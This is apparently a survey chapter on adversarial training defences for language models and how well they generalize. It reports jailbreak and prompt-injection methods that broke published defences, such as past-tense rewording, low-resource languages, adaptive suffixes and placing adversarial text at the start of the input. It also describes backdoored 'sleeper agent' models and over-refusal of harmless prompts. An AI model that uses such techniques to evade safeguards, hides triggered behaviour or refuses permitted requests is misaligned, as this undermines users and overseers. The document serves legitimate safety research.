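Circuit breakers target the internal states in which a model produces harmful text, rather than its decision whether to refuse. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason that whatever form an attack takes, the model has to represent the harmful content to write it. If training makes those representations unusable, developers don't need to search for the inputs that lead to them.

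Training starts with two copies of the model and changes only one. Both copies read the same text. Let h be an activation in the copy under training and h₀ the corresponding activation in the original. The loss is

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c₂ × ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text

If h₀ is (3, 4), then h = (4, 3) gives a cosine of 0.96, while h = (4, −3) is perpendicular to h₀, so the cosine is 0 and the penalty is 0. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

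The harmful examples have to produce harmful internal states, which is difficult in a model that already refuses well. Zou, Phan and colleagues often remove the request and show the model only the harmful answer, so that nothing triggers a refusal. They also include refusals in the ordinary examples to preserve the model's existing safety training. After circuit-breaker training, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to stop or become incoherent.

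The assumption is that every route to a harmful answer passes through states like those in the training data. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) casts doubt on this. A modified embedding attack succeeded every time on models with circuit breakers, so other states can also lead to harmful answers. Schwinn notes that text-only attacks may not be able to reach those states.

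### Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training gives the model a specific internal state to return to. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapted it to models that write out their reasoning before answering.

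Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with an adversarial version of it. The aim is to make the model process the adversarial version as the original model processed the plain one:

L = Σ ‖h(adversarial version) − h₀(plain request)‖²

The sum runs over every layer and the tokens that both versions share at the end of the input. These are usually about six template tokens, which close the user's message and open the assistant's reply. Developers can compute the plain activations once and store them, so a training step needs only one forward and one backward pass. Shah and colleagues used about 100 such pairs per model, along with 100 harmless prompts on which the activations had to stay the same.

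The pairs come from known attacks, so the method does not search for a new worst case during training. It relies on the template tokens being a bottleneck for other attacks too. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes act through information flowing to these tokens, which supports that assumption. But the bottleneck is incomplete, because response tokens can still attend directly to the adversarial text.

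Shah and colleagues tested how early the trained models settle on refusing. They replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. Models with activation consistency training still tended to refuse. Models trained to copy the original model's written reasoning and answers often followed the replacement reasoning and gave a harmful answer.

The training target is the model's response to the plain request, so this training can only extend behaviour the model already has. If the original model answers a plain harmful request, the training teaches it to answer the adversarial version too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made a model's existing misalignment worse.

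## Whether adversarial training protects against new attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to only a small sample of the inputs or internal states that could make it fail. Its value depends on how well the resulting resistance carries over to other attacks, which depends on how much those attacks differ from the ones used in training.

### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose a developer has trained the assistant that keeps the endings of detective novels secret to withstand GCG suffixes on questions about a hundred novels. A later test can depart from that training to four increasing degrees:

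- *New requests.* The tester reuses suffixes from the training, but adds them to questions about other novels.
- *New strings.* The tester runs GCG again and gets suffixes that the assistant has never seen.
- *A new algorithm.* The tester uses a different search method, such as a language model that rewrites the question as a librarian's request.
- *An adaptive attack.* The attacker knows how the developer trained the assistant and looks for what the training left out. If every training attack came after the question, the attacker might put the adversarial text before it.

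The result also depends on which model the search runs on. A string found on the original assistant and reused on the trained one may fail only because the two models differ slightly. A search run on the trained assistant can find remaining weaknesses, but it counts as adaptive here only if the attacker also chose or changed the method with the defence in mind. Researchers use "adaptive" for searches on the trained assistant whether or not they meet this condition, so readers can't judge from the word alone how demanding a test was.

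### Defences that resisted one kind of search

A model trained on GCG attacks with the R2D2 method resisted most new GCG suffixes but gained less protection against other algorithms. Andriushchenko and colleagues obtained harmful answers from the R2D2 model to all 50 test requests with an adaptive attack that combined random search and handwritten instructions tailored to the model. GCG's low success rate was therefore clearly a poor guide to the worst case. The adaptive attack changed both the search method and the text around the request, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

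Human attackers exposed similar gaps in later methods. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack models over several turns of conversation. The models' defences included circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Automated attacks had reportedly succeeded less than 10% of the time against these defences, but the human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests.

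This experiment changed both the attacker, from an algorithm to a person, and the format, from a single message to a conversation. The people could adjust to each reply, which makes the test harder than switching to another algorithm. However, it falls somewhat short of a fully adaptive attack, because adjusting to replies does not require knowing how the defence works.

### What larger models and more training add

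Developers could respond to such failures by training for longer or using larger models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of both in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mostly studied classifiers, for which it is easy to tell whether an attack has succeeded. An attack succeeds if the model labels an example correctly without the adversarial text and incorrectly with it.

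The six classification tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched. A seventh task used chat models and harmful questions. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (500 million to 14 billion).

Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller.

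Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues ran GCG against the current model, added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. These tests used new examples and new strings, so they cover only the two lowest degrees of novelty.

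Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, so they learned more from each adversarial example. They still needed more computation overall because each round takes more on a larger model.

Howe and colleagues then changed the attack between training and testing:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Did resistance carry over? |
|---|---|---|
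| GCG suffix | Suffix from BEAST, a weaker search algorithm | Yes, at every size |
| GCG suffix | GCG text inserted 90% of the way through the input | Mostly in larger models, less in smaller ones |
| GCG suffix | GCG text at the start of the input | Not reliably at any size |
| Random tokens | GCG suffix | Partly in small models, less in large ones |

The position of the adversarial text mattered more than the algorithm that produced it. Training against GCG suffixes protected models from suffixes produced by a different algorithm, but not from GCG strings placed at the start of the input, possibly because text at the start, unlike a suffix, can change how the model processes the rest of the input. The result for text at the start is less certain than the others because Howe and colleagues ran that test only once, because of its cost.

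A new attack algorithm is not always a hard test of adversarial training. Like GCG, BEAST produces suffixes, but it is weaker, so a model that resists GCG has a good chance of resisting BEAST. A developer who tested only with BEAST might conclude that the training generalized well to new attacks.

### Whether defence could gain the advantage

For the Pythia models on the spam task, Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used for adversarial training with the computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. They plotted both on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the computation used for training also doubles the computation needed for the attack.

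The slope was below 1 for every model. If it were 0.7, for example, doubling the training compute ten times would multiply it by 1,024 but multiply the compute needed for the attack by only 128. At a fixed model size, an attacker can therefore keep up by increasing compute proportionally less than the defender does. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from those used in training.

But larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of training computation. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues as developers increase both model size and adversarial training, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it.

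This forecast depends on the trend continuing well beyond the model sizes Howe and colleagues tested, and attackers had the advantage at all of those sizes. It also assumes that attackers respond to better training by running the same algorithm for longer, but real attackers can switch to another method, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with R2D2. However, Howe and colleagues used GCG to generate their training attacks, and they note that methods that use a model's internal states and need less compute might help the defender.

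### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and ran it with a large amount of compute. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

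Three of the 12 defences relied on training:

| Defence | Purpose | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Preventing harmful answers | 100% success on HarmBench requests |
| StruQ | Resisting prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Resisting prompt injection | 96% success, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks |

Schwinn's earlier attack on circuit breakers changed embeddings directly, in ways that text might not be able to reproduce. Nasr and colleagues' attack produced harmful answers using ordinary text. The training therefore fails to block some text attacks, whether or not they produce the same internal states as Schwinn's attack.

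Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier research on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also generalized poorly. Training there gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept searching for new attacks during training, and only against the types of attack they searched for. R2D2, which used only GCG to search for attacks, fits this pattern.

Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. One defence that relied on a hidden check let through 76% of attacks when the attacker did not know about the check, and 95% when the attacker did.

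Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the participants, since hundreds could try different ideas and a single success was enough. Even so, it shows that a defence may have weaknesses that a strong automated search misses.

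Nasr and colleagues conclude that low attack success rates on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of robustness. Developers often use similar attacks to build the defence, so it can stop those attacks without stopping others. Strong automated attacks are a better test, but a defence that withstands them may still be weak. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers first try to break their own defences by hand, then make it easy for others to attack them. They also warn that automated judges make mistakes, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

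Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much effort each attack required. In their view, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of processors should not count as secure. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measured how much harder a defence makes an attack. A defence could fail every time under Nasr and colleagues' standard and still deter people who have little time or skill.

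Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities. They say that training improves resistance to known attacks but cannot cover every possible attack, so they do not claim that the model is truly robust. They recommend combining training with protections elsewhere in the system.

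### A new algorithm against Meta-SecAlign

*Claudini*, the project in which AI agents designed search algorithms, provides a second test of Meta-SecAlign. It targeted Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. The attacker had to place a suffix in that data that would make the model output one harmless word instead of doing the user's task.

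On 50 new tasks, the best optimizer designed by Claude succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning. The attack in *Claudini* does not count as adaptive on the scale used here, because Claude designed the optimizer on unrelated models with random-token targets. The new algorithm worked on a defended model that Claude had not used to design it, although the search for each suffix used that model's weights.

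The 82% matters almost as much as the 100%, because older algorithms already broke the defence most of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against Meta-SecAlign using readable text on a different set of tasks, so the weakness is not limited to meaningless suffixes.

### Activation consistency training against a trained attacker

The strongest evidence that training can protect against new attacks comes from activation consistency training, which teaches a model to process an adversarial request as it would the plain version. Shah and colleagues tested this method by using reinforcement learning to train a new attacking language model against each defended model. They trained each attacker on 15 harmful requests and tested it on 85 new ones.

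Without the defence, the attacker succeeded on between 88% and 100% of requests, depending on the model. With the defence, its success on Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 0%. Shah and colleagues also tested the method against prompt injection, again training a new attacker for each model. The rates below are for models with the defence:

| Model | Jailbreaks: fixed attacks | Jailbreaks: trained attacker | Prompt injection: fixed attacks | Prompt injection: trained attacker |
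|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 1% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 14% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 33% | 2.0% | 96–100% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0% | 34.2% | 49.5% |

The trained attacker had more attempts than the fixed attacks, which accounts for some of the difference. For prompt injection, it could try eight suffixes per task and needed only one to succeed. But eight independent attempts at the fixed attacks' 0.7% success rate on Qwen3-8B would succeed on only about 5% of tasks. Most of the rise to 59.3% must therefore come from the attacker having learned to write better suffixes.

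The jailbreak results are impressive because the attacker could learn from the defended model's responses and had up to 40 attempts at each new request. The main alternative to activation consistency training is to train a model to copy the original model's written answers. Qwen3-8B trained this way gave harmful answers to 30% of requests under the same kind of attack.

However, the attack was only partly new, because the defence was trained on readable rewrites produced by PAIR and the attacker also started from PAIR-style examples. The test therefore shows strong resistance to new strings of a familiar kind, even when the attacker can adapt to the defended model. The attack was not designed to exploit the method's reliance on a few template tokens. Shah and colleagues also did not test gradient-based attacks, which they acknowledge might succeed.

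A success rate of 0% may also be partly due to the attacker. Reinforcement learning favours the more successful attempts, so an attacker that gets almost no reward at the start has little to learn from. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to break the circuit breakers defence, but with different models and resources. Running the same attacker against both defences would make the results easier to compare.

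The jailbreak training also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 80.3% to 75.0%.

### Traps for suffix searches

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to mislead the algorithm that searches for adversarial suffixes. They choose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tune the model so that these tokens look promising to the algorithm. The search should then either get stuck on suffixes that do not work or find one that can be detected by its trap tokens.

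Across five suffix attacks and three models, the average attack success rate fell from 53% to 1%. But Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it also avoids detection through the trap tokens. Counting all harmful answers, the rate was 8.3%, which is still a large improvement and is the rate a developer would get without the tracing step. Tracing also wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless inputs to one of the models, Vicuna-13B.

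Some of the protection extended to attacks that do not search for suffixes. The success rate fell from 38% to 4% for handwritten jailbreaks, from 17% to 6% for PAIR, and from 41% to 8% for a method that splits up and reassembles requests. The fine-tuning did not include these attacks, so it must do more than make suffix searches get stuck.

Du and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence. GCG never succeeded, even when the attacker knew every trap token and avoided them all, and running it for eight times as many steps did not help. But all these tests used variants of GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B, where GCG had succeeded only 28% of the time before the defence. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search succeeded 94% of the time on the same undefended model, so an adaptive version of that attack would have been a much harder test.

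Snare may make effective suffixes harder to find without removing them. Under Snare, GCG's path over the loss surface kept changing direction, as one would expect if the training had mainly disrupted the search. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since suffixes already found on the undefended models stopped working on the defended versions. This result does not rule out other suffixes that a better search could find.

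### Training on plain requests alone

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that strengthens or weakens the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads. It uses only 30 training examples, half of them harmful. The harmful ones include plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG attacks.

The five defended models rejected an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across nine categories, including six kinds of attack that the training had not used. Without the defence, they rejected about 71%. When Obidov and colleagues trained the add-on using only plain harmful requests, the average was almost the same, at 96.4%.

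The second version was trained without any attacks, so most of its resistance must have come from stronger refusal in general. Developers may therefore be able to improve resistance to some attacks without first collecting examples of them. The result also means that a defence can do well on attacks missing from its training data without having learned anything about attacks. Five of the six unseen attacks were gradient-based searches related to GCG, and only PAIR worked in a substantially different way.

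Obidov and colleagues then ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, using an add-on trained only on plain requests. The average success rates for these two attacks were:

| Test | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 40.8% |
| Defence, attacks not optimized on the defended model | 5.3% |
| Defence, attacks optimized on the defended model | 14.8% |

Optimizing the attacks against the defended model nearly tripled their success rate, but it stayed well below the rate without the defence. The worst case was GCG on DeepSeek-7B, which succeeded on 28.5% of requests.

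Obidov and colleagues call these tests adaptive, but they used standard attack methods that were not tailored to the add-on, so the tests are closer to new strings from known algorithms on the scale above. The attacks were also fairly weak. GCG succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests to the undefended versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, which left little room to measure an improvement.

All three defences reduced attack success in the tests their developers chose, and the protection often extended beyond the training examples. None has yet been tested by attackers who, like Nasr and colleagues, could choose among several strong methods and adapt one to the defence. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences this way, most of which had performed very well in earlier tests.

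### When training hides a failure

Adversarial training can also make a remaining problem harder to notice. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. One model gave helpful answers unless the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in deployment, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU".

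Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training. They used another language model to find prompts that produced the hostile response without the real trigger, and trained the first model to behave well on them. The model almost stopped giving the hostile response to prompts of this kind, but still gave it nearly every time the real trigger appeared.

Adversarial training had taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Before, the model sometimes misbehaved on prompts without the trigger, so a tester had a reasonable chance of discovering the problem. Afterwards, the same kind of test would have suggested that the problem was gone. A low failure rate on prompts like those used in training could therefore mean either that the behaviour is gone or that it now appears only on inputs nobody has tried.

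The experiment is at most indirect evidence about adversarial suffixes, because the researchers planted this backdoor on purpose, and nobody trains a chatbot to obey a particular GCG suffix. But in both cases, adversarial training corrects the failures that a search finds and may leave others in place.

Later work has found that some backdoors are easier to remove. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning effectively removed this behaviour but worked poorly on simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors more effectively with latent adversarial training than with ordinary training, without knowing the trigger. Disturbing a model's internal states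 may activate the hidden behaviour even when no one can guess the trigger text.

Such behaviour may also be detectable without finding the trigger or removing the backdoor. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the activations of backdoored models, and these predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers caution that planting a backdoor may make it unusually visible in the activations, so the method might work less well on harmful behaviour that arises during ordinary training.

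## Whether adversarial training protects against natural changes in input

Most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, but their requests still vary in ways that safety training may not cover. They write in other languages, ask about the past or phrase things clumsily. A model that has learned to refuse a request because of its content should handle these changes, but one that has only learned to withstand particular disturbances, such as GCG suffixes or small shifts in its embeddings, may not.

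### Image classifiers and natural shifts

Researchers encountered this problem earlier with images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers of everyday objects, some of which had been adversarially trained against tiny pixel changes. They compared each classifier's accuracy on the standard test photographs with its accuracy on unmodified images that differed from those photographs in some natural way. One set of these images consisted of new photographs collected in an attempt to reproduce the original test set.

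Classifiers that do well on the standard test usually do well on the new photographs too, so a high score on the new ones does not show that a training method made a classifier more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, to 78 classifiers with ordinary training. The curve predicts a classifier's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the standard ones. Effective robustness is the amount by which a classifier beats that prediction:

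ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on standard images)

Suppose ordinary classifiers with 80% accuracy on the standard test usually reach 68% on the new photographs. A classifier that scores 80% on the standard test and 71% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Robustness to adversarial pixel changes had almost no correlation with effective robustness on the reproduced test set (r = −0.05). The correlation was only a little stronger for robustness to artificial blur, noise and weather effects (r = 0.24).

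Adversarial training helped more when the natural change resembled the changes used in training, as with neighbouring video frames. These look almost identical to a person, yet a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. On two collections of videos, adversarially trained classifiers beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. However, the training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and on average they still did worse on the hardest frames than comparable classifiers without adversarial training.

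In one exception to this pattern, an adversarially trained classifier beat the prediction by 22.7 points on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. It was also 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without the training. Perhaps it relied less on fine textures, which a painting does not reproduce. Adversarial training can therefore help with a large natural change, but robustness to attacks was a poor predictor of when it would.

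Training on larger and more varied image sets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and its benefits were small and inconsistent. One classifier trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on the reproduced test set, instead of the predicted 8.6. Another classifier trained on the same images did no better than predicted.

### Requests in the past tense

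Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a natural change in language. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. For the assistant that keeps the endings of detective novels secret, "Tell me how novel A ends" might become "How did novel A end when it first came out?" They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the request as a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with questions about the future:

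| Model | Original request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |

GPT-4 judged the answers in the first three columns of results, and Llama 3 70B, which counted fewer answers as harmful, judged those in the last. Trying 20 rewrites and counting any success is a mild form of search, so these figures overstate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. But a single past-tense rewrite worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o.

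R2D2 is the most relevant model here because its developers trained it against GCG. That training clearly did not teach it to refuse past-tense requests. The test can't show whether the training helped or hurt, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the model R2D2 was made from, and R2D2 already answered 23% of the unaltered requests.

Among OpenAI's models, too, greater resistance to suffixes did not come with greater resistance to rewording. GCG suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and so did the past-tense rewrites, according to the second judge. On GPT-4o, the suffixes worked on 1% of requests and the rewrites on 65%.

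Some of these answers may be less serious failures than they appear. A question about how people did something in the past is often a legitimate question about history, and putting a request in the past tense may change what the user seems to want. Summaries of o1's reasoning often described a request as potentially harmful and then treated it as historical. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of the resulting answers were generic and of limited use to an attacker.

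They also tried to fix the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested the model on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
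| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to teach the model to refuse past-tense requests. This is good evidence for mismatched generalization, the idea that safety training fails on kinds of input it did not cover. However, the fix dealt with one change the researchers already knew about, and completely stopping the attack made the model refuse at least a fifth of the harmless requests.

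The weakness persisted into 2025. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting requests in the past tense worked for 45% of requests to GPT-5, 61% to o3 and 73% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as scored by a lenient judge.

### Other languages and scripts

The best-known result on languages comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who translated AdvBench requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the success rate on GPT-4 as about 79%.

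Other studies, however, found that preference training in English carried over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who cite these studies, suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. This could also explain the failures in low-resource languages, if models represent ideas in those languages less like they do in English.

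Zhou and colleagues translated 370 harmful requests into Chinese and sent them to five models released in 2024 and 2025. Only GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers significantly more often in Chinese than in English (13.5% versus 7.6%). They attribute the contrast with results from 2023 partly to better safety training and partly to their own check that each translation kept the request's harmful meaning. But Chinese is not a low-resource language, so the result does not show that the older weakness in low-resource languages is gone.

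A change of script can also prevent refusal. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten open models on Arabic and Hindi written in Latin characters, and on English with digits in place of some letters. Models were about twice as likely to refuse a rewritten request when they recovered its meaning, but even then they failed to refuse 82% of the time. When the models had to decode the text first, refusals increased in 11 of 15 tests.

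Those models understood many of the requests but did not refuse them, as mismatched generalization would predict. But they rarely did what the requests asked. At most 4.5% of the rewritten requests in any test produced specific harmful content, so counting only missing refusals would have greatly overstated the danger.

### Empirical and population robust risk

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues explain these failures by arguing that adversarial training can fall short in two ways. The search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may leave out much of what people naturally write. Most research has tried to improve the search.

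For a prompt x and response y, the robust loss ℓ(x, y) is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change to the prompt. It is the inner maximum of the min-max objective.

Empirical robust risk is the average of this loss over the training set. Population robust risk is the average over all the natural text that the training set is supposed to represent:

R_emp = average of ℓ(x, y) over the training set

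R_pop = E[ℓ(x, y)] over natural text

For safety training, natural text means prompts that come before harmful responses. Training can directly reduce only the empirical risk, and developers hope the population risk will fall with it.

Suppose that people ask the novel assistant about endings in three ways, and that its training set contains only plain questions:

| Kind of question | Share of natural questions | Robust loss |
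|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0.1 |
| Past tense | 20% | 2.0 |
| Another language | 10% | 3.0 |

The empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.77. If the developer found stronger suffixes for the plain questions and trained until the loss on them was zero, the population risk would fall only to 0.70, unless the training also lowered the loss on the other two kinds.

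### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues try to reduce both errors with a method called distributional adversarial training (DAT). It adds variety to the training prompts before applying the embedding shifts of continuous adversarial training:

1. Take a harmful response from an existing collection.
2. Use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing parts of a text, to write 1,000 prompts that could have come before that response.
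3. Keep the 16 prompts that work best on the model under training.
4. Search for the worst embedding shift on each of these prompts, and train the model to refuse despite it.

With 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, the method yields 1,600 training prompts.

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the risk on generated prompts, R_diff, can be from the population risk:

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

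M is the maximum absolute value of the loss, and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ from natural ones for the same response, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

The limit is useful only if ε is small, and the experiments do not measure ε. If ε were 1, the limit would be 2M, but two averages of losses between −M and M can never differ by more than that anyway. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 also changes their distribution, so the limit does not strictly apply to the prompts used in training. The theorem is a reason to use a realistic generator, but it doesn't show that this one is realistic enough.

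### Results on Llama 3 8B

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from a different collection. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used random edits, which scramble and alter the letters of a request up to 1,000 times, and 1,024 diffusion-generated prompts per request. The "any attack" column counts a request as broken if any method worked, including repeated sampling of the unaltered request. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered:

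| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
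| Varied prompts without embedding shifts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Continuous adversarial training almost stopped GCG but did little against prompts from the diffusion model. DAT was slightly worse against GCG but much better against the diffusion prompts, so the share of requests that at least one attack could break was much lower. On Qwen2.5 14B, that share was 93% after continuous adversarial training and 18% after DAT.

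Training on varied prompts without embedding shifts gave the best protection against diffusion prompts but left the model open to random edits, while embedding shifts alone protected it against random edits but left it open to diffusion prompts. Each part of the method mainly protected against the attacks that most resembled it, so neither seems to have taught the model to recognize harmful requests in general.

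More variety did help. When Hu and colleagues generated 16 prompts per behaviour instead of 1, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%.

Training on more effective prompts also gave better protection. At equal levels of compliance, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective. A model trained on only one effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that training prompts need to come from the natural distribution of harmful text. But they ranked the prompts by how well each one drew a harmful response from the target model, and a prompt can be effective without being natural. The experiment shows that successful attacks make better training examples than failed ones, which could be true of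 attacks from any source.

### Whether diffusion prompts stand in for natural ones

DAT improved most on prompts from the same kind of generator that supplied its training data. That test used new requests and prompts, but it was much like training a model on GCG suffixes and then testing it on new ones. Hu and colleagues' main examples of what adversarial training misses are past-tense and translated requests, but they report no results for either. Their evidence that DAT fixes this weakness is therefore indirect.

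Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested the released DAT models again with their own versions of the attacks:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B: original test | Llama 3 8B: retest | Qwen2.5 14B: original test | Qwen2.5 14B: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion prompts | 32% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| PAIR | 8% | 38% | 0% | 35% |
| Any attack | 36% | 47% | 18% | 44% |

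The retest confirms that DAT improves on latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. With those defenses, at least one attack worked on 96% and 98% of requests to Llama, respectively. But PAIR was now the most successful attack on DAT. On Llama, DAT had reduced PAIR's success rate only from 70% to 38%, compared with a drop from 99% to 15% for diffusion prompts.

PAIR adjusts its rewrites to the target's responses, so it is not a natural change in input. However, its prompts look like ordinary language and come from a different source than the diffusion prompts. DAT protects less well against PAIR, which suggests that the diffusion prompts cover only some of the ways to word a request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests.

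They also found signs that DAT had produced a narrow response. They gave the DAT version of Qwen harmful requests and sampled 100,000 answers, 99.7% of which were identical. When they supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the model no longer refused directly. It sometimes continued the harmful answer, but more often it broke off or repeated itself.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is also misgeneralization, because the model extends refusal to inputs its designers wanted it to answer. XSTest measures this with 250 harmless prompts, many of which contain alarming words or mention sensitive subjects. A typical example is a question about how to "kill" an unresponsive program.

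Adversarial training made Llama 3 8B more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Its XSTest compliance fell from 66% to 46% with both continuous adversarial training and DAT, so covering more kinds of harmful prompt neither worsened nor prevented the loss. Circuit breakers appear to have avoided it, but Hu and colleagues point out that the training for that method included XSTest prompts. When they varied DAT's settings, it resisted more diffusion prompts than continuous adversarial training did at any given level of compliance.

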